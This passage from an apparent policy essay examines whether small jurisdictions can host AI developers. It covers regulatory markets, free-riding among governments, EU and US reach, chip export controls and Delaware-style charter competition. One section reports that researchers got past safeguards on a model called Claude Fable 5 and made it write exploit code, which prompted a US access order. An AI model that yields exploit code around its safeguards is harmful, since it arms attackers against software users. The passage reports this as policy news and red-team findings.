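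Failures can also harm fewer people in a small jurisdiction. If a faulty tool harms one user in a thousand and everyone uses it, it harms about 89 people in the Cayman Islands and 340,000 in the United States. But a small population also makes rare harms harder to detect. If the tool seriously harms one user in 50,000, there is roughly a one in six chance that the Cayman Islands would see no cases, even if every resident used it. Small hosts are therefore better suited to testing whether a licensing procedure works than whether a product is free of rare dangers.

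### Competing on trust

Deasey-Weinstein says small states are "not asking for a lower standard" but for a different way to meet the same one. Her case rests on speed and practical evidence, and the European Union's recent difficulties strengthen it. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some of them until August 2028. Only 8 of the 27 member states had named their single points of contact. She doubts that countries with a fraction of the EU's resources can adopt its model, and wants larger countries to treat small ones as testing grounds from the start.

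The argument for Hong Kong, which has its own legal system under Chinese sovereignty, is diplomatic. In *Hong Kong can take the regulatory high road amid US-China AI decoupling*, Tong (2026) proposed that the city act as a bridge between the American and Chinese AI industries. She was writing two weeks after the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to two new models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. A developer or customer worried about a repeat might well value a place that both sides trust. It is doubtful that Hong Kong can be that place, because Washington has treated it like the rest of China for technology export controls since 2020.

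Some supporters of competition among governments want low taxes and light rules rather than high standards. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups, mostly for those reasons. The essay compares governments to restaurants, with McDonald's serving people better because there is a Burger King across the street. Like Tiebout's model, the comparison fails when a choice affects people who didn't make it, as when a shipowner picks a lenient flag and the crew, and any coast the ship pollutes, bear the consequences.

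A small jurisdiction can compete on trust only if buyers abroad can tell a careful regulator from a lax one. A new AI licence has no record for them to judge, so places with an established reputation in another field have an advantage. The Cayman Islands at least has a financial regulator that foreign banks already know.

### Private regulators with public licences

A small government that wants to be careful needs people who can test advanced AI, but it may not be able to hire them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes using licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several companies or non-profits to achieve it by their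 own methods. Every car maker would have to hire one of these regulators and could switch to another.

The proposal's example for frontier AI is biological weapons. Private testers would attack a model to try to make it help someone produce a dangerous toxin. To get a licence, a testing company would have to convince a government's expert group that its methods justify high confidence in the models it passes. The group would raise its requirements as attacks improved.

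A developer that can choose its own regulator has a reason to pick the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government audits results and can suspend or revoke a private regulator's licence, so regulators have to compete on cost and convenience rather than leniency. Rivals also have a reason to report one another's cheating, and a government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. How well this works depends on how likely a cheating regulator is to be caught. If leniency would win a regulator $5 million in extra business and losing its licence would cost it $100 million, cheating pays whenever the chance of losing the licence is below 5%.

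Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that such schemes have failed before. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies judged the safety of investments without formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their errors. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and its oversight was badly underfunded before the two 737 MAX crashes. Hadfield and Clark also warn that a field with only two or three developers may not support several competing regulators. Frontier AI has only slightly more developers than that.

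A small country could gain a lot from such a market because it could license private regulators that larger countries had already vetted. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven firms that check facial recognition systems for fairness. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of ordinary people, like juries. In their example, Canada licenses all seven, Japan distrusts the juries, and the United Arab Emirates distrusts the data inspections. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, even though the countries never agreed on a common rule.

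A small country is less convincing as the main supervisor. If one private regulator paid a large part of an island's public revenue, the island's government would hesitate to revoke that regulator's licence. Canada could still refuse to accept the regulator's approvals, but this would protect Canadians only from products sold in Canada, not from a dangerous test or training run on the island.

El Salvador takes an easier route by accepting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as evidence of reasonable efforts. Hadfield and Clark object that this standard leaves the technical detail to the company, which sets its own fairness and safety objectives and documents its progress towards them.

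### Why governments wait for one another

Brandeis didn't explain why any state would volunteer to be the laboratory. An experiment costs money, and if it succeeds, other governments can copy it for free. Each government therefore has a reason to *free-ride* by letting another pay for the experiment and then using the result.

In a hypothetical group of ten similar islands, each could try a new way of licensing medical AI. A trial costs $3 million and has a 50% chance of success, independently of the other trials. A success is worth $10 million to every island, since all can adopt it. An island on its own would run a trial, because it expects to gain $5 million for its $3 million. Once one island is running a trial, though, a second island gains from running its own only if the first trial fails and its own succeeds. The chance of that is 25%, so the second trial is worth $2.5 million to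 that island, which is less than it costs. The island therefore waits, as do the other eight, even though a second trial would be worth $25 million to the group. Each trial up to the fifth would be worth more to the group than it costs, but only one takes place.

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, worked out that a central government would experiment more than independent local ones when the local governments are very alike, because each can then learn almost as much from a neighbour's trial as from its own. A larger number of local governments also makes this more likely. Having several different policies to try can reverse the result, since a government learns more from testing something new than from repeating its neighbour's trial.

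Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, had already challenged Brandeis's optimism, though later economists describe her argument in different ways. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, credit her with showing how free-riding weakens politicians' incentive to experiment. Kotsogiannis and Schwager (2004), in *Policy Innovation in Federal Systems*, attribute her result to political risk. According to Strumpf, the politicians in her model gain by outperforming their neighbours but don't react strategically to them. On each reading, leaving policy to many governments can produce fewer experiments than Brandeis hoped.

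If copying is the problem, the natural remedy is to pay governments for what others learn from them. In the example, the second island would lose only $500,000 by going ahead, so the other nine could grant it slightly more than that and secure a trial worth $25 million to the group.

Kotsogiannis and Schwager suggest that political ambition can also motivate experiments. In their model, two state governors run for president after one term. An able governor experiments to prove her ability to voters, and also because she can apply the results to the whole country if she wins. This may describe American governors well, but a president of El Salvador or a chief minister of the Isle of Man has no larger office of this sort to win.

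Small hosts are also motivated by the revenue that developers bring. If its own trial would attract $1 million in fees, the second island in the example has a reason to go ahead after all. But it would earn those fees for attracting a company, whether or not anyone learned anything from the trial.

Outsiders may also do much of a small host's policy work. *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (Tyler and Gerken, 2021) argues that networks of interest groups, activists and funders do most of the work behind new policies in American states. A government with a handful of officials is likely to need such help even more. Developers employ the outsiders with the most expertise in frontier AI, and will probably suggest trials that suit themselves.

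### Why separate trials may not help one another

Callander and Harstad extended earlier models by letting governments choose what kind of policy to test, as well as whether to test one. In their model, two governments each pick a policy, which may suit one of them better than the other. Each then decides whether to pay for a trial that might make its policy work better. After both see the results, each keeps its own policy or copies its neighbour's, though a copied policy may fit badly.

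Given the costs and odds in the island example, both islands will run trials only if copying the other's policy would cost each at least $2 million in poor fit. If their needs are so similar that copying would cost just $1 million, each is tempted to wait. Surprisingly, the model predicts that each island will deliberately design a policy that suits its neighbour less well, so that the neighbour has to run its own trial. If the cost of a poor fit rises with the square of the distance between policies, the two policies end up twice as far apart as the ones the islands prefer. Each island then expects to gain $3.75 million, compared with $4.25 million if both had tested their preferred policies. Ideally, they would have chosen policies that were closer together than those, so that each could make better use of the other's success.

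An island might design its AI trial around its own trust law and its single hospital, and produce nothing that Kenya or Canada could use. Callander told Andrews (2015) in an interview that a state with no ties to its neighbours chooses "a policy that fits me perfectly" over one that would suit both. This is much easier to believe than Manx officials making a data law awkward just to stop Jersey from copying it.

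Callander and Harstad conclude that independent governments may do best when they differ somewhat, because they then have less reason to free-ride. *Laboratories of Democracy: Policy Experimentation under Decentralization* presents a rival model in which politicians care about their careers. In that model, leaving policy to local governments produces more learning only if the districts are sufficiently alike. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a group of similar offshore finance centres would make a better laboratory than a mixed group of small states.

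The remedy in Callander and Harstad's model is a tournament, in which governments experiment separately and a central authority later imposes one policy on all of them, favouring one that has succeeded. This gives each government a reason to run a trial and to choose a policy that others could accept, since it may otherwise have to adopt its neighbour's. Callander's example is the Massachusetts health insurance reform, which supplied elements of the national law passed under President Obama. However, some governments must give up a policy that suited them, and the tournament can discourage trials that are likely to succeed, since a government may have to abandon even a successful policy.

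El Salvador, the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong share no central authority. The closest substitute would be the government of a large market that announced in advance what evidence it wanted and promised to adopt, or at least recognise, the best-performing approach. That would reward small hosts for useful trials without threatening to impose someone else's policy on them.

### What makes a trial an experiment

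A host that calls itself a laboratory should decide what question it will test before the trial starts, such as whether a human check on automated loan decisions cuts wrongful refusals by at least a fifth. Otherwise it can wait for the results and advertise whichever number looks best. A company could complete the application for El Salvador's sandbox without saying what result would count as a failure.

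The host then has to measure what happens and compare it with what would have happened anyway. The plan to bring xAI's chatbot Grok to Salvadoran schools over two years offers an unusual chance to do this. If a lottery decided which half of the schools got Grok first, researchers could compare the pupils' test scores after a year. If every school got it at once, or the best-equipped schools went first, researchers would struggle to separate the chatbot's effect from other influences on the scores.

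Others can learn from the trial only if the host publishes the results, including failures. A regulator in Kenya, for example, can't use results that are reported only to the host's own agency. The developer wants customers and the host wants more developers, so neither has much reason to volunteer bad news. A larger country could change this by refusing to recognise any licence whose test results were secret.

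The harm also has to stay with people whose government agreed to the trial. A delivery robot can't leave the island, but an AI agent with internet access can defraud someone on another continent from a server in the host jurisdiction. To test such systems, the host would have to cut off or tightly control outside access, or get the consent of the other countries at risk.

Finally, the host needs the power to end the trial. Listokin recommends sunset clauses, under which a law lapses after a set period unless the legislature renews it. Such a clause can end a trial rule even if the developers who benefit from it lobby to keep it. It can't recall a model whose weights the developer has already published, so before the trial begins, the host should decide whether to allow publication.

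## The case that large markets and chip suppliers decide

Some people think a frontier developer mostly follows the rules of the countries that buy its products and supply its computers, wherever it registers. The Isle of Man, for example, has about 85,000 residents, so a developer could lose every customer there and hardly notice, and the island makes no advanced chips. The worry about lax hosts and the hope for useful ones both assume, by contrast, that developers care what rules a small host writes.

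The influence of large markets and chip suppliers depends on what a developer moves to a small jurisdiction. They mostly decide the outcome for sales and the largest training runs, but have less influence over copying data for training, models that anyone can download, and models that a company never sells.

### Why a large market's rules spread

Strict rules can spread from one place to another, just as lax ones can. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the *California effect*, after the state's limits on car exhaust. American federal law let California set tighter limits than the rest of the country. The state's market was too big for any large carmaker to give up, so the companies designed cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the engineering, they had less reason to fight similar limits elsewhere. They also had some reason to welcome them, because a rival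 that sold only in laxer states would then have to spend the same money. Congress raised the national standards to match California's in 1990.

The effect works because California regulates the product. The state can keep a dirty car built in Japan off its roads, but it cannot regulate the smoke from the factory. A large market can likewise require tests of a chatbot before its residents use it, but it has much less control over a training run abroad.

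The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a related argument about the EU in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. A company that has to meet strict European rules may decide to meet them everywhere, even if no other government changes its law. Bradford gave five conditions for this, and frontier AI meets some of them better than others:

| Condition | Frontier AI in the EU |
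|---|---|
| The market is too big to give up | Largely met: about 450 million people, many of them well off |
| Officials can enforce the rules | Uncertain: the EU's AI Office is new and wants to hire the same experts as the developers |
| The government wants strict rules | Partly met: the AI Act is strict by world standards, but the EU has delayed some of it |
| The target of the rules can't move away | Met for customers, not for training runs |
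| Companies prefer one version for the whole world | Depends on the rule |

The last condition matters a great deal in practice. Suppose the EU required a developer to train its model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents. Training a second model without those refusals for everyone else would cost millions and gain the developer almost nothing, so people in El Salvador would get the same model as Europeans. If the EU instead required a notice on the sign-up page, the developer could show it only to Europeans. A company can also withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 when it released new models that could interpret images but kept them out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation there.

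Where Bradford's conditions hold, a lax host offers developers little. If a developer earns $3 billion a year in Europe and spends $30 million to meet European rules, El Salvador's lighter rules save it nothing unless it gives up the $3 billion. A developer with no European customers doesn't need to spend the $30 million in the first place. Lax hosts should therefore appeal most to companies that sell only in lax markets or don't sell at all.

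### How the AI Act applies outside the EU

Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, the customer's location determines whether the law applies. The Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is roughly the company that develops the product and markets it under its own name.

The Act also covers companies abroad when people in the EU use the output of their systems. For example, a company on the Isle of Man might use a local server to rank job applicants for a bank in Frankfurt. The company sells no software in the EU, but the Act applies to it because the bank uses its rankings there.

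A foreign developer of a general-purpose model must appoint a representative in the EU before it sells there. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the authorities' questions. If the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The European Commission supervises these developers centrally and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, twelve times the $50 million licence fee in the earlier example of a lax host.

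Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, unless the developer tests the product in real-world conditions. A developer could therefore run a dangerous experiment on a closed network in El Salvador without breaking the Act, even if it planned to sell a safer version in Paris a year later.

A fine also works only if the company has something to lose in Europe. The Italian order against ClothOff showed how hard it is to enforce a decision against a distant company with few local assets. Fines are easier to enforce against frontier developers because they have European offices, staff and large corporate customers.

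### Countries that mainly use AI

A country without the EU's buying power can still control how local companies use AI. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish developer states, mainly the United States and China, from deployer states, whose companies adapt and use models built elsewhere. They argue that even small deployer states can enforce rules on those companies. Costa Rica, for instance, could fine a clinic in San José for using an untested diagnostic chatbot, and it wouldn't need help from the United States or El Salvador.

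They argue in part that companies of this kind will be numerous and fairly small, so no single one can hire away most of the country's AI experts. A clinic that pays for proper tests also has a reason to complain about a rival that skips them, and such complaints give the regulator free information.

The argument is weaker when a developer sells directly to the public. If a Costa Rican teenager signs up for an American chatbot, the regulator has no local clinic or software company to fine. The country could block the website or order payment companies to stop serving it, but it would then be dealing with the developer itself. Hacker and colleagues are much less confident about that case and say that only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their digital rules abroad.

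One proposed remedy is for deployer states to cooperate in the bodies that write international technical standards, where each country's delegation usually has one vote. The AI Act lets companies show compliance by following recognised standards, so a good standard could affect American and Chinese developers who want European customers. But governments that want a weak standard to attract developers also get a vote.

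A country may not want its own rule even if it can enforce it. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. Developers can choose the most lenient regulator if countries accept one another's approvals, but they face dozens of rulebooks if every country insists on its own rules.

Small markets suffer most when countries each require their own safety test. Suppose 50 countries do so, at $2 million per test. A developer that expects to earn $500 million in Germany will pay for the test there, but it will stay out of Costa Rica if it expects to earn only $1 million, and Costa Ricans will go without the product. Costa Rica would do better to accept a test that the developer has already passed elsewhere, as long as it can trust the tester.

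Lancieri and his co-authors expect this pressure to produce clubs of countries that have similar interests and agree on common rules. They also expect some countries to turn inward, and the clubs to struggle because so much money and power is at stake. A small host would probably gain more from belonging to a club that includes a large market than from issuing a lenient licence that nobody else accepts.

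### Who controls the computing power

Frontier developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, and American companies dominate the supply. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026), Toma, a business consultant, put the US share of the world's frontier AI computing power at about three-quarters and the American share of Europe's cloud market at around 70%. He gave no source for either figure. The first matches a 2025 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues that the United States hosted about 75% of the capacity of the AI supercomputers they had identified, and China about 15%. Their data covered only 10–20% of the world total, so these shares are rough.

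In 2025 researchers at Oxford found that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres, and that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the centres that other organisations rent for AI work.

The chips also depend on a few companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them mainly in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines TSMC needs. American export law covers many of these chips even when they never pass through the United States, because companies design or make them with American technology.

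Electricity is another obstacle for small hosts. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, more than El Salvador consumes. Several developers are building sites of that size or larger.

The United States briefly planned to ration chips by country. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, exempted eighteen close allies and limited most other countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. El Salvador and Austria were not among the eighteen. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes.

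The US government has since relied more on licences for particular countries and buyers. Sales of the most advanced chips to China and the Gulf states need its permission. In November 2025 it allowed two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In January 2026 it began considering sales of Nvidia's somewhat older H200 chip to China case by case. For El Salvador, export law is probably now a smaller obstacle than electricity and money, but a future administration could bring the caps back.

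President Trump has also threatened to stop American companies from taking their data centres abroad. On 20 November 2026 he said they could still build in other countries, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", and said his administration would not let a planned data centre in Finland go ahead.

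Trump gave no rate, date or list of companies, and he admitted he hadn't yet told his own officials. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and Democrats had just won control of Congress, as ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) reported. So far the tax is only a threat. If it took effect, it would hurt the Nordic countries and the Gulf more than the smallest hosts, which have few data centers to lose. It might help hosts that offer only a legal home, because a developer could register there and keep its servers in the United States.

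### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a home state can act against a developer. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems against attack.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

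Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

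The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyberweapon workable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

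The order's legal basis was also shaky. The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet it restricted access for people from everywhere. Harvard Law Review doubted that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. The user never receives the model's weights, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

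Under the department's own rules, showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs isn't an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That exemption weakens a similar objection the department could raise, that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them.

Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein was less dismissive in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He found the legal framework plausible on its face, particularly for the weights and perhaps for answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon, but thought a ban on all foreign use was harder to justify. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law didn't cover such access.

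A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, before any court had settled the question. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July and kept negotiating over wider access to Mythos.

Anthropic's concessions included a new filter, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, staff to help with tests, and a share of its computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "work diligently with the US government on protocols and standards", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's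 Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. It delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and limited the model to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety tests but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

A small host has far less influence than Washington over AI users abroad. If El Salvador cancelled every protection in Article 19, a chatbot user in Tokyo wouldn't notice. Washington cut off that user's access in one evening, using a legal theory that might have failed in court, and won lasting commitments from the company within three weeks.

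A government may not use such power well. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the order took a product off the market, but the ability that worried the government remained available in other models. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

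### Austria's offer

The order gave other governments a reason to court American developers. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner for technology, to suggest that the EU explore bringing Anthropic to Europe. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values" that would suit the company. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reported on 28 June that he hadn't explained how this could happen and expected people to doubt it was possible. Anthropic didn't immediately comment. Fable was available again three days later.

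Anthropic would have come fully under the AI Act, which is stricter than most American law, so Austria wasn't offering lax rules. The company's complaint in June was about an unpredictable order rather than strictness as such. Toma notes the irony that critics had long expected Europe's rules to drive AI companies away, and now an Austrian minister was presenting legal stability as an attraction.

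He doubts that moving would free a developer from US government control. The company would still need American chips and cloud services, and a government that controls an essential supply can put pressure on everyone who depends on it. If Anthropic moved to Vienna but kept running on Amazon's servers, an order against Amazon could still affect it.

The move would also be difficult because Anthropic would have to send its existing models' weights out of the United States to run them from Austrian servers. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law, so the Commerce Department could try to stop the departure with another "is informed" letter. A developer that wants to escape its home country's control would do better to leave before it has a valuable model, but young companies usually need American investors and chips the most.

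Unlike El Salvador and the Isle of Man, Austria also belongs to the EU, a market of 450 million people. If even the EU would struggle to take a frontier developer away from the United States, a small host outside such a market has little chance. Such a host may still attract a subsidiary, a test programme or a company that hasn't yet built anything the US government wants to control.

### Copyright and the place of training

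Copyright gives a developer a better reason to move. Training usually involves copying large numbers of books, pictures or web pages, and each country's copyright law governs the copying done on its territory.

Singapore has one of the most generous copyright exceptions. Its Copyright Act 2021 allows anyone, including a commercial company, to copy works for "computational data analysis", which includes using pictures to train a program that recognises pictures. Copyright owners can't opt out, and a contract can't override the exception. The company must have lawful access to the works, so it can't bypass a paywall. It can't use the copies for any other purpose, and it can share them only to let others check its results or for joint research.

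The EU also lets commercial developers copy works they can lawfully access, unless the copyright owner has reserved the right, for example in a form that web crawlers can read. Suppose a developer has lawful access to 10 million photographs it wants to train on, and the owners of 4 million have reserved their rights. In France it may copy 6 million and must ask permission for the rest, which would cost $40 million at $10 a photograph. In Singapore it may copy all 10 million without paying for permission.

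The AI Act is meant to remove this advantage. According to recital 106, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU should respect these reservations, wherever it copied the works. If the rule works, the developer in the example must leave out the 4 million photographs or pay for them, even if it trains in Singapore.

This may not work, because a recital can guide judges but can't create a duty by itself. The binding text, Article 53, requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and specifically mentions the reservations, but doesn't mention copying abroad. A developer could argue that EU copyright law has never governed copying in Singapore, so a policy to comply with it changes nothing there. The Commission can fine developers that break Article 53, but a photographer would still have to sue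 under ordinary copyright law.

British courts have considered whether importing a model trained abroad can infringe copyright. Getty Images dropped its claim against Stability AI over training but kept a narrower one, that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by offering the finished model, Stable Diffusion, in Britain. British law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. On Getty's reading, a developer would gain much less from training abroad.

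In November 2025 the High Court rejected this claim. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article". But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights didn't store copies of Getty's photographs, so the model wasn't an infringing copy. Getty won only a limited part of its trade mark claim, over images in which early versions of the model had reproduced its watermarks. In December the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright point.

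A week after the London judgment, a Munich court took a different view of memorised works. It held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, because simple prompts could make the models reproduce them. The two cases involved different models and evidence. But if more courts follow Munich, a developer could face claims wherever it distributes a model that has memorised protected works, and where it trained the model would matter less.

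For now, a developer can still save money by choosing where to train, particularly if it doesn't sell in the EU. But it needs chips in the chosen country, because if it trains elsewhere on the same works, it makes new copies under the law of that other country. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it has little spare land or power. A jurisdiction with permissive copyright law and no large data centre can attract small training runs but not the largest ones.

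### What markets and suppliers miss

A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download may have no European sales to lose. The AI Act still applies if the developer makes the model available in the EU, and open models above the systemic-risk threshold get no exemption from the main duties. But a company with no European assets might ignore a fine, and nobody can recall published weights. A small jurisdiction could do real harm by giving such a company a safe legal home. The large suppliers would have their best chance to intervene earlier, while the company was still renting or buying chips to train the model.

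**Remote access to computers abroad.** A company registered in Próspera doesn't need chips on Roatán, because it can rent thousands of them over the internet. If it rents from an American company, the US government can order the supplier to cut it off. Foreign suppliers are harder to supervise. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and used rented servers with Nvidia chips to train AI models on the data. No chips had to be shipped to China. The House's bill on remote access targets this kind of arrangement.

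Control over chips is strongest for the most expensive training runs, but the cost of reaching a given capability is falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued, a result that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper. Only a few companies could afford a $1 billion run, and a government could watch each of them. Thousands could afford a $16 million run, and some would be small enough to move to whichever jurisdiction scrutinized them least. The frontier would also have advanced, so chip suppliers could still matter for the newest capabilities after losing control of older but dangerous ones.

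The United Arab Emirates has only about 11 million people, but it has money, energy and a government that can approve large projects quickly. G42 and several American companies are building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirates could therefore offer developers the attractions of a small host along with computing power that El Salvador can't provide.

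American licences still give Washington strong leverage over Gulf projects. Before the chips are delivered, the United States can refuse to sell them. Afterwards, it can mainly threaten to withhold repairs, software and the next generation of chips. That threat is serious for a country that wants to stay at the frontier, but much weaker for one content to use its existing chips for another four or five years.

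Market rules depend on a product reaching customers, but a company can keep a powerful model for its own use. An investment fund in the Cayman Islands might train a model to trade shares, and an AI developer might use its best model to build the next one. According to another recital of the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model only internally, as long as the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

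California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large frontier developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. That works because the largest developers have their staff and offices in California. If one of them moved its internal research to a small jurisdiction and kept only a sales office in San Francisco, the law would still apply, but state officials would find it much harder to check whether the summaries were true.

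## Does competition lower standards when outsiders bear the cost? Company charters

American states have competed to register companies for well over a century. Delaware, with about a million residents, is the legal home of roughly two-thirds of the largest American companies, most of which have no head office or factory there. It is the best-studied example of a small jurisdiction that earns money by writing rules for businesses based elsewhere.

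### How a company chooses its law

A company's *charter* is the document that creates it under one state's law. Founders in Ohio can get a Delaware charter by filing a short form, paying a fee and naming an agent in Delaware to receive legal papers. Under the *internal affairs doctrine*, courts across the country apply Delaware law to disputes among the company's shareholders, directors and managers. If the directors sell a warehouse to the chief executive's brother at half its value, a shareholder in Ohio sues them under Delaware law. But if one of the company's trucks hits a cyclist in Ohio, Ohio law normally decides what the company owes, whichever state issued its charter.

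Delaware earns roughly $2 billion a year from company taxes and fees, close to a third of its general budget and about $2,000 per resident. Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, a Colorado company, pays Delaware $200,000 a year but would pay Nevada $650, according to *The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026). In return, Delaware gives companies the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide business disputes without a jury, and a century of rulings that help lawyers predict how it will decide new cases.

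### Whether investors keep states honest

William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, called this competition a "race for the bottom" in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). Managers usually propose where a company should incorporate, so a state that wants incorporation fees has a reason to please them. Cary reviewed Delaware's rulings and concluded that its judges were too lenient towards managers who enriched themselves at shareholders' expense. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies and let states compete above them.

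Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that investors would pay less for shares in companies governed by bad law. Suppose a state's rules let managers divert $10 million of a company's $100 million annual profit. Investors who know this will pay about 10% less for the shares. The company then raises less money whenever it sells stock, and a rival can buy it cheaply, replace the managers and move its charter to a stricter state. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore incorporate in a state whose law investors like.

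In *Law as a Product* (1985), Roberta Romano explained why companies trust Delaware in particular. A state that depends on company fees would hurt itself by making its company law worse, and Delaware's constitution requires two-thirds of both chambers to amend the company statute. Romano also found that share prices tended to rise around the time companies changed their legal home, but many moved just before an acquisition or a stock sale, so some of the rise may reflect those plans.

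By Romano's logic, El Salvador's promises to AI developers would be more believable if the country depended on their fees, but it would then find it harder to turn away a dangerous developer.

### Costs that never reach the share price

Lucian Bebchuk's *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992) accepted part of Winter's argument. If a rule makes routine mergers cheaper, managers and shareholders both gain, and states have good reason to offer it. Bebchuk expected competition to fail when a rule lets managers take a lot from shareholders or protects managers from takeovers. A law that helps managers block hostile bids also weakens the threat of takeover, which was supposed to discipline them.

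Competition also fails when a rule affects people who own no shares in the company. If a rule saves a company $10 million by imposing $50 million of harm on its neighbours, well-informed investors will pay more for the shares. Winter's mechanism, working as he described, then rewards the state for adopting a harmful rule. Bebchuk therefore wanted federal law to cover matters with large effects on outsiders. He returned to the subject in *Competing Views on the Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (2022), still disagreeing with the scholars who trusted competition more.

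This part of the debate matters most for AI because many of the people an AI accident harms will be neither shareholders nor customers of the developer. Consider a developer worth $20 billion that runs a 1% annual risk of an accident doing $100 billion of damage to outsiders. Courts can take everything the company owns, but they normally can't make shareholders pay more than they invested. The shareholders' expected loss is therefore $200 million a year, while the expected damage is $1 billion. If removing the risk costs $300 million a year, doing so would benefit society but leave the shareholders worse off. Every American state now limits shareholders' liability in this way, although California made them pay a share of company debts until 1931.

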